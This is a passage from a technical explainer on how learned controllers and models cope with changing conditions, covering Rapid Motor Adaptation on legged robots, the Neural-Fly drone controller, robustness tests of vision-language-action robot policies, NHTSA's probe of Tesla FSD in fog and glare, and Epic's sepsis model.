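In step 3, the program lets the simulated robot walk with the adaptation module's estimates of z from the start, when they are still random, and pairs the resulting stumbles with the true z. It trains the module on these pairs, collects new runs with the improved module, and repeats. If the simulated robot walked with the true z during data collection, it would walk well, and the training data would include only good walking. On the real robot, an early wrong estimate would then cause a stumble, and the module would have to estimate z from readings unlike any in its training data, a distribution shift caused by its own errors.

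The network's weights do not change on the real robot, so the drift that ruins entropy minimisation over long streams cannot occur. A wrong estimate can still make the robot fall, but misleading readings drop out of the history after half a second.

### Simulated and real walks

The table shows averages over three training runs with 1,000 simulated walks each. The conditions ranged slightly beyond those in training and changed about once a second on average.

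| Method | Walks completed (%) | Share of the time limit before a fall | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that knows the true z | 76.2 | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| One policy for all conditions | 62.4 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Estimating the 17 values directly | 56.5 | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Adjusting z by trial walks | 41.7 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

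The single randomised policy looks cautious, covering about a tenth less ground before a fall than the adapting robot did in the same time. Yet it completed more walks than two of the adaptive methods. Adjusting z by trial walks took 40,000 steps of practice, which is far too slow for conditions that change every second. Adaptation therefore beats a cautious policy only if it is fast and accurate enough.

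Outdoors, the real robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and bushes without a failure. It got down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 percent. Its training had included neither stairs nor sinking ground. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oily patch in 90 percent of runs. In one of these runs, the estimates changed soon after the first slip and kept their new values while the ground stayed slippery. Indoors, the robot stepped down from a height of 15 cm in four of five trials.

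Kumar and colleagues attribute some of the failures to sudden drops on the stairs and to rocks that blocked several legs at once. The method can't estimate anything until a disturbance occurs, and a large enough disturbance knocks the robot over before it can adapt, whereas a camera could show the step in advance.

### When the estimates are poor

A two-legged robot has less margin for error. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Cassie, a life-sized robot with ten motors. The encoder compressed 147 values into 8 numbers, and the estimator used a history of about two seconds. The estimator's error stayed high, probably because the joint sensors do not measure everything that matters. The base policy had trained with perfect values of z, and it performed much worse with the estimates.

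They added a third stage of training, in which the estimator stays fixed and the policy learns to walk with the estimator's imperfect estimates. In simulated walks of up to 20 seconds, this raised the average time before a fall from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, compared with 14.2 seconds for a policy that knew the true values. The robot also moved much more smoothly. When the estimate was fixed after the first moment, the robot fell after 7.1 seconds on average, though such an estimate is poor from the start because it is based on hardly any history.

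This study gives less support to the objection about over-caution. On ordinary ground, both a single policy from domain randomisation and the adapting policies could follow all 147 combinations of forward and sideways speed. The single policy's average error in forward speed was 0.087 metres per second, against 0.085 for the adapting policy with the third stage of training. All the policies had trained with friction coefficients of 0.3 or above. On slipperier ground, with a coefficient of 0.2, the single policy lost its balance, while the adapting ones kept walking.

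### Neural-Fly

O'Connell and colleagues worked on a drone that has to follow a precise path in wind. The unknown here is the force of the air on the drone, which depends both on the wind and on how the drone is moving. Their method, Neural-Fly, separates the two:

force ≈ φ(x) · a

A neural network φ takes the drone's state x, such as its speed and tilt, and returns a set of features. The network stays fixed after training, and only the coefficients a, which describe the wind, change in flight. Because the force depends linearly on these coefficients, updating them takes about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that costs around $20.

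The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in a wind tunnel, two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds between 0 and 6.1 metres per second. With so few wind speeds, overfitting is a danger. A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt indicates the wind speed. The network could learn to recognise each of the six speeds by the tilt and memorise the matching forces, which would be useless at any other wind speed.

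To prevent this, a second network h tries to guess the wind from the features, and the feature network trains to minimise

Σ ‖measured force − φ(x)·a‖² − α · (error of h in guessing the wind).

The second term rewards features that h cannot use to distinguish the winds, so information about the wind has to go into the coefficients. With this term, the coefficients for different winds separated more clearly on a plot. This shows that the term affects the features as intended, but it is only indirect evidence that the drone flies better.

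In flight, the program updates the coefficients continuously. For a single coefficient, the rule is

rate of change of a = −λa + (Pφ/R)(y − φa) + Pφs.

The first term pulls the coefficient slowly back towards zero. In the second term, y is the force that the program calculates from the drone's measured acceleration, so the coefficient rises if this force is larger than predicted. The third term uses the tracking error s, which combines the drone's errors in position and speed, so the estimate of the wind force rises if the drone drifts downwind of its path. R is the noise in the force measurement, and a large R makes the coefficient respond less to that measurement. The program adjusts the gain P so that uncertain coefficients change faster.

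The table gives the average distance, in centimetres, from a figure-eight path. The last column is for a wind that varied between 6.1 and 10.9 metres per second. INDI and L1 are existing adaptive controllers that estimate the force directly, without learned features.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with slow correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
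| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's update, no learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including winds up to twice as strong as any in its training. Features learned from a lighter drone of a different design worked almost as well. The drone using Neural-Fly also flew through gates only 25 cm wider than itself in a wind of 3.1 metres per second.

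Outdoors, in winds of up to 4.9 metres per second, the drone's average error was 7.5 cm, about twice the indoor error at a similar wind speed. Indoors, infrared cameras measured its position to within about a centimetre. Outdoors, it relied on satellite navigation, which is less precise and also makes the force measurement noisier.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is at most

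C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖),

taking the largest value over time. Here d is the part of the force that the features cannot represent, ε is the measurement noise, ȧ is the rate at which the wind's coefficients change, and the Cs are constants. The error therefore never has to reach zero. Better features, better sensors and steadier wind all reduce the limit, but the theorem does not say how large d becomes in a wind unlike those in training. O'Connell (2023) later extended the approach to drones with spare motors, so that they can detect and compensate for a motor that fails completely.

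### How much history to use

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) covers changes to the robot's own body. Its estimator outputs physical quantities, such as the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk, instead of abstract numbers, so engineers can check them. It uses the last 0.4 seconds of readings (20 readings at 50 a second). When the researchers suddenly restricted a joint or added a load, the estimates reached the new values within 0.4 seconds.

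That is exactly how long the last reading from before the change stays in the history. A simpler estimator shows why the length of the history matters. Suppose a robot measures its load 50 times a second, with independent noise of standard deviation 2 kg in each reading, and estimates the load by averaging the most recent readings. Someone then puts a 5 kg load on its back.

| Readings averaged | Time they span | Typical error from noise | Average estimate 0.2 s after the load arrives |
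|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 s | 0.89 kg | 5.0 kg |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 0.45 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 50 | 1.0 s | 0.28 kg | 1.0 kg |

Using a longer history of readings averages out more noise but delays the response to real changes. A neural network can do better than a plain average, for instance by giving more weight to the newest readings when they disagree with older ones. But it still faces this trade-off, because a single odd reading may be noise or the start of a real change, and only later readings can show which.

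In Li and colleagues' recorded data, the estimates improved as the history grew to about 50 readings, then stopped improving or got worse. They chose 20 as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency. The robot's body stayed the same throughout each recorded walk, so outdated readings cannot explain why very long histories did worse. Perhaps longer histories are harder to learn from. Because the body never changed during a walk, the comparison also omits the main drawback of a long history, the delay after a change, which is another reason to choose fewer than 50.

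Neural-Fly eases the trade-off between fast response and noise in another way. The force of the air changes with every turn the drone makes, so a controller that estimates the force directly has to respond fast, which lets in more noise. Neural-Fly's learned features account for the drone's own movements, so their coefficients have to follow only the wind, which changes more slowly. In varying wind, adding these features to the same update rule cut the average error from 12.1 to 6.9 cm.

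Li and colleagues tested their method on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of 15.7 kg, with ten trials for each condition.

| Change, present from the start | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| One leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

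The robot used the stiff leg as a crutch, and under a load it lowered its body and kept its feet on the ground for longer. The gains are clear, but walking with a locked leg or a 5 kg load is still far from reliable. With five successes in ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 20 and 80 percent. The researchers showed only individual examples of changes in the middle of a walk, so there is no success rate for the case where fast recovery matters most. Even if the estimate is right after 0.4 seconds, the robot may not yet be walking steadily.

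The comparison favours adaptation in one respect, because the policy "without adaptation" had learned to rely on a description of the robot's body and was now given the description of an undamaged, unloaded Go2. In the A1 simulations, too, a policy trained with information about the conditions did worse without it than a policy trained without any. A randomised policy with no such input would have been a fairer baseline.

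### Outside the trained range

Controllers often coped when a familiar quantity exceeded its training range. The A1 had trained with loads of up to 6 kg and carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forward either. In such cases the controller probably has to do more of what it already does, such as pushing harder.

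Neural-Fly still loses accuracy in stronger wind. Its error was 54 percent lower than INDI's in still air, but only 14 percent lower at 12.1 metres per second. Caltech's *Rapid Adaptation of Deep Learning Teaches Drones to Survive Any Weather* describes that wind as a strong breeze in which it would be hard to use an umbrella, so the claim of "any weather" goes beyond what the tests showed.

It is harder to predict how a robot will handle a new kind of disturbance. An estimator trained on friction and load can represent a disturbance only as a change in those quantities. The responses the A1 had already learned happened to work on sinking sand, but not on some rocks and stairs. Neural-Fly's own calculations could be used to detect a disturbance it cannot model. If the gap between predicted and measured force stays large however the coefficients change, the features do not fit the situation,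 and the drone could slow down or land.

### Robot arms with noisy cameras

Robots that handle objects usually need cameras, so they face the same input noise as photograph classifiers. Many now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the tomato sauce" and output arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tasks under seven kinds of change. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six models completed. The image noise includes blur and colour distortions.

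| Policy | No change | Image noise | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 51.4 | 16.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 15.8 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 75.8 | 66.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 4.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 19.3 | 1.1 |

Success on clean images poorly predicted success on noisy ones. UniVLA completed more tasks than π0-fast on clean images but only a third as many on noisy ones. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three policies with a wrist camera still completed 43 to 67 percent of their tasks.

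Fei and colleagues blame overfitting to narrow cues in the training tasks. Success fell sharply when they moved the target objects, which suggests that the policies had partly memorised where to reach. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without instructions as with them.

Newer policies do somewhat better on the same test. *DIVA* (2026) explains that the test's rules forbid training on its altered tasks. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 84.0 percent under image noise and 69.7 percent with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent over all changes but only 60.9 percent with a moved camera. In both cases, the policy's developers ran the test themselves.

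The policy π0.5 came within about two points of *ΔWAM*'s overall score. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on another set of simulated tasks. Its success rate fell from 90 to 2 percent when black lines covered half of each image, as a faulty video signal might cause. Strong Gaussian noise lowered it only to 87 percent.

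In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven policies through 93,800 simulated attempts with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The policies' success rates were between 79 and 97 percent without disturbances and between 40 and 63 percent with them. Covering part of the image reduced success the most on average. Under mild, medium and strong motion blur, π0.5 kept 67, 36 and 0.5 percent of its success rate without disturbances. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent at all three strengths. Because its loss did not grow with the amount of blur, the loss may have some other cause. TBD-VLA kept almost none of its success rate when it lost the readings of the arm's own position. A policy that tolerates one failing sensor may depend completely on another, so developers need to test each sensor separately.

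One remedy is to train the policy to choose the same action for clean and corrupted images, much as AugMix trains for consistent class probabilities. *RobustVLA* (2025) takes this approach and reports that noise, dead pixels and blur make policies misjudge the edges of objects.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues instead left the policy unchanged and added a second network to repair images before they reached it. With black lines covering half the image, the repair raised π0.5's success rate from 2 to 87 percent, but the network had been trained on the same kinds of fault. It also lowered π0.5's success under Gaussian noise, which the policy already tolerated, from 87 to 79 percent. With SmolVLA, a smaller policy, success on clean images fell from 43 to 33 percent. Such a network is therefore best switched on only when a separate check finds a fault that the policy cannot tolerate, such as black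 lines across half the image, which should be easy to detect.

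## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person at the wheel watches the road. It relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead, so low sun, fog or dust can leave it without usable input. Tesla therefore added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras no longer work well enough and alert the driver, who must then take over. Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether the system gives these warnings and whether it gives them in time.

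### The investigation from 2024 to 2026

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas on October 17, 2024, after four crashes that Tesla had to report under a standing federal order. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car crashed after entering an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions three weeks after opening the evaluation, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

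On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and the estimated number of cars had grown to 3,203,754, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. An upgrade is not a finding of a defect, and an engineering analysis can end with a push for a recall or with the case closed.

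NHTSA also narrowed its question. In 2024 it described the possible problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A system that cannot drive in fog could still avoid the second failure if it detects the fog and hands control to the driver early enough.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, many with long lists of sub-questions, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answers were due on August 12. Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to September 23 in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include requests for the data on each crash, Tesla's internal tests, the history of changes to the system and the design of the driver alerts. Digital Trends'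 *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on October 13, still described the analysis as under way. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the case were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

### Findings and suspicions

NHTSA's firmest finding is that, in the crashes it had reviewed by March 2026, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the system again missed such conditions or warned too late for the driver to react. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it reported that in each of these crashes FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. This last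 finding may not apply to all nine crashes in the official count, because at least one, the crash that killed the pedestrian, was a different kind of collision.

The agency is more cautious in its conclusions about the detector. It says the data "raise concerns" about both the original and updated versions, and its July letter still uses the term "alleged defect". In the letter, the agency also infers from the circumstances of the nine crashes that the drivers may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening.

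Tesla introduced the detector in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. It started work on the update on June 28, 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

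On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could preserve differences in brightness that processing would discard. It could not recover parts of the image where the sensor has reached its maximum reading, and it would help much less with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

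The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. The count also depends on the definition. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was active at any time from 15 seconds before it began, while Tesla's safety report uses five seconds. If FSD hands control to the driver in thick fog ten seconds before a collision, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla does not.

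Estimating the crash risk in poor visibility requires the distance driven in those conditions as well as the number of crashes. Tesla reports about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on and 0.66 million for the average US driver. Nobody has independently audited these figures, and they combine all weather conditions. If poor visibility accounted for 1 percent of the distance and made a crash ten times as likely, the overall crash rate would be only 9 percent higher than in clear conditions, so a serious weakness in fog would barely change the overall figure.

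The same applies to the version that Tesla began to roll out in November 2026 with the claim of "25x better handling of safety critical cases". Tesla has not said how it defines a critical intervention or what it compared the new version with. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better speed handling in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. The looser monitoring is an odd change for a system whose fallback is the driver, since higher speed leaves less time to take over.

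### Missed fog and false alarms

A degradation detector has to decide whether to warn based on an uncertain measurement, such as a loss of contrast. Suppose it gives every minute of driving a score. In clear conditions the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in degraded conditions the mean is 2. The detector warns when the score exceeds a threshold. The table shows the result for 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them in degraded conditions.

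| Threshold | Degraded minutes detected | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 13 | 54% |

With the lowest threshold, the driver gets an alert every six minutes, and 19 out of 20 are wrong. Most people would soon ignore them. The highest threshold removes nearly all the false alerts but also five out of six correct ones. The trade-off is this harsh partly because clear minutes are 99 times as common as degraded ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alerts.

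Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that conditions are degraded, M the cost of a missed warning and F the cost of a false alarm, warning is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when

p > F/(F + M).

If a missed warning does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should warn as soon as the probability that a warning is needed exceeds 1 percent. But the harm from a false alarm isn't fixed, because each one makes the driver a little less likely to react to the next alert. That harm therefore includes some of the crashes that later warnings fail to prevent.

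In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for its reasons, which are not public, and for any studies of the effect on drivers. A softer alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss a real one. The agency has also requested the thresholds and the counts of correct, false and missed detections for two components, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, along with the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data. With these figures, NHTSA could fill in the table above for the real system and see whether Tesla trained it on enough examples of the conditions in which the cars crashed.

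A better measurement can reduce both errors. Averaging four independent readings halves the spread of the scores, and a threshold of 1 then gives only 2.3 percent false alarms and 2.3 percent misses. Averaging adds delay, as it did for the robots that averaged their load readings. Successive camera frames are so similar that independent readings might have to be half a second apart. The fourth reading would then come 1.5 seconds after the first, and a car moving at 30 metres per second would have travelled 45 metres in that time.

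### When the network stays confident

It would be simpler to do without a separate detector and let the driving network report when it is unsure. The trouble is that a network's confidence is only reliable for the kind of data it learned from. Take a sensor whose reading x has an average of +1 if there is a vehicle ahead and −1 if there is not, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and let both cases be equally common. The probability of a vehicle is then

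1/(1 + e^(−2x)),

and a network with enough training data will learn this formula. For a reading of 2 it gives 98 percent. Now let the variance of the noise rise to 4. The right probability for the same reading is 73 percent, but the network still answers 98. Over all readings, its accuracy falls from 84 to 69 percent while its average confidence rises from 84 to 88 percent, because the noise produces more extreme readings and the network takes extreme readings for clear evidence.

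Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found a similar problem in real image classifiers. As corruptions became more severe, accuracy fell and confidence matched accuracy less closely. Adjusting confidence using clean held-out images did not solve this, but averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked comparatively well. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that calibration declined less under data shift in recent networks, especially those without convolutions. Sui and colleagues' results with vision-language models show that the problem remains.

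Confidence is also of limited use in driving because a network that looks for vehicles assigns it only to those it detects. If fog hides a lorry completely, there is no low confidence to trigger a warning, and the output may look the same as for an empty road. The crashes in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead would fit this description, although NHTSA has published nothing that shows what the network calculated then. The system needs some measure of how far away the cameras could detect a vehicle if one were there.

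### Seventy-five metres

A correct warning is useful only if the driver has time to act on it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start to brake covers 75 metres first. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another

30²/(2 × 7) = 64 metres.

The alert therefore has to come at least 139 metres before an obstacle for the car to stop in time. If it comes one second before impact, the car is 30 metres away and hits the obstacle before the driver touches the brake.

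A handover is riskier in fog because the driver cannot see the obstacle either. If visibility is 60 metres and the driver again needs 2.5 seconds, the car can stop within the visible distance only if it is travelling at about 16 metres per second (59 km/h) or less. A car that enters the fog at 108 km/h is too fast for a safe handover, even if the warning is correct, and would have to slow down at the edge of the fog.

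Slowing down automatically during the handover cuts the stopping distance from 139 to 113 metres. If the car decelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, during the 2.5 seconds the driver takes to react, it covers 69 metres instead of 75 and slows to 25 metres per second. Braking unnecessarily carries a risk, since the driver behind may not expect it, but gentle deceleration gives that driver more time to react than an emergency stop would.

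In its letter, NHTSA asks about the same chain of events in Tesla's system: how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. NHTSA also asks about any braking or steering at the moment of disengagement. All three delays come before the driver's 2.5 seconds.

That figure also holds only if the driver is paying attention, and NHTSA is looking into whether Tesla encourages drivers to pay attention. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. They include the claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions", and a video of a man making espresso with his seat pushed back. In earlier correspondence, NHTSA had expressed concern that a function might encourage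 drowsy drivers to use FSD, contrary to Tesla's own manuals. The driver of a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California on October 13, 2026, reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Nobody has confirmed that FSD was active, and there is no evidence that poor visibility played a part. But even a well-chosen alert threshold does not allow for a driver who needs half a minute to wake up and understand where he is.

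### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Most companies developing driverless cars combine cameras with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and often with lidar, which uses laser light. Tesla also used radar until 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk explained the decision to remove it. He argued that vision had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than signal, and that pure vision would be safer than the combination. He conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this, saying such radars were already available then and are now common. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

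Both sides have a point, as a simple example shows. Suppose a camera and a radar each measure the distance to the car ahead, with independent errors. The camera's standard error is 1 metre in clear weather and 10 metres in fog, while the radar's is 3 metres in both. The best combined estimate weights each sensor by the inverse of its variance, so in clear weather the camera gets a weight of 0.9 and the radar 0.1.

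| Method | Error in clear weather (m) | Error in fog (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Radar alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Plain average | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Fixed weights, best for clear weather | 0.95 | 9.0 |
| Weights adjusted to the conditions | 0.95 | 2.9 |

Musk's argument holds for a plain average of the two sensors in clear weather, because that average is less accurate than the camera alone. With the right weights, adding a second sensor never makes the estimate worse, but in clear weather the improvement is only 5 percent, which might not justify the cost and the extra software. In fog, the radar reduces the error by more than two thirds if the system detects that the camera has become unreliable. Most of this benefit disappears with fixed weights, so sensor fusion, the engineering term for combining sensors, also needs a way to detect degradation.

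A car with both radar and cameras can more easily detect that a sensor has failed. If the radar measures a vehicle at 60 metres and the cameras detect an empty road, the conflict is evidence that one of the two has failed. Several cameras facing the same sun or fog produce far fewer such conflicts, because they tend to fail together.

Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly disturbs them. Lidar uses light, which dense fog scatters much as it scatters the light reaching a camera. Radar's weakness is in measuring direction. If a radar can only separate objects that are at least 4 degrees apart, that angle spans 7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, or about two lanes, so the radar may not be able to tell a stopped car in its own lane from one on the hard shoulder. At 1 degree the width is 1.7 metres, which fits within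 a lane, and this is why much of the dispute is about high-resolution radar.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of ImageNet-C to three collections of driving data. They simulated 27 corruptions of camera pictures and lidar measurements, including weather, sensor noise and movement, and tested 24 programs that locate vehicles and people in three dimensions. Programs that used cameras alone were extremely vulnerable to corrupted pictures, and those that combined cameras with lidar were more robust. Corruptions due to movement greatly reduced the performance of all the programs. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models, mainly with corrupted camera pictures, and found that models with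 better results on clean data tended to be more resilient too.

These benchmarks measure how well a program locates objects, mostly under simulated faults. They do not test Tesla's network or measure crashes, and the advantage they show for lidar is not direct evidence about radar. But they are evidence against the view that a second sensor generally adds more error than information.

NHTSA wants Tesla to explain a document titled "Radar Saves Us" and has asked for the messages, tests and data behind it. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek believes the document almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title, because the contents are not public.

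Cars with more sensors still need a fallback. In April 2023 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that several driverless Waymo cars, which carry cameras, radar and lidar, had stopped in thick fog and blocked a street. Stopping on a quiet street was probably safer than driving on, but on a motorway in the same fog, other vehicles could hit a stopped car.

### Braking for nothing

A car can also react to a hazard that does not exist. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas after drivers filed 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking at highway speed. The inquiry covered about 695,000 cars by the time NHTSA closed it in July 2026.

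Missed hazards and false braking trade off against each other, as missed fog and false alarms do. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 30 percent of stopped vehicles and a radar misses 10 percent, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle misses only 3 percent, but it also brakes for every false detection by either one. A car that brakes only when both agree has very few false alarms but misses 37 percent, more than it would with the camera alone. In practice, Tesla's objection to conflicting sensors is mainly that engineers have to decide which one prevails, and each simple rule makes one of the errors worse. A rule that accounts for how reliable each sensor is at that moment can do better than either of these rules.

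A camera-only system faces the same choice in setting how much evidence of an obstacle is enough to brake. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with the number of correct, false and missed detections for each. It also asked whether any of these changes made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla needed until September 23 to provide eight of its answers, including this one.

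## Hospital models when patients and equipment change

Sepsis is a reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure until afterwards who had it. Many hospitals run software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when a score is high. Like the fog detector in a Tesla, this software has to trade missed cases against false alarms, but outside researchers have measured both kinds of error in the sepsis software.

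### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems sells patient-record software, which 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that adds up weighted facts about a patient, including any orders for antibiotics, and converts the sum into a probability. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company developed it on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

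The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's documents list an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,500 stays in their hospital and measured 0.63, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports.

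At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. It flagged 18 percent of all stays, or about 7,000, and only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had given most of these sepsis patients timely antibiotics anyway. In the other 183 stays they had not, which comes to one such patient for every 38 flagged.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also pointed out, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. That last point is fair, and a hospital with enough staff might accept 37 other checks for each of them. The threshold argument is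 weaker, because the model missed 67 percent of cases even at the low threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. Changing the threshold also can't change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he considered its definition of little use to hospitals and patients.

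An order for antibiotics is an excellent predictor of sepsis because it means a doctor already suspects an infection. A later study excluded such clues by using only data from before the first tests or treatment, and the model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

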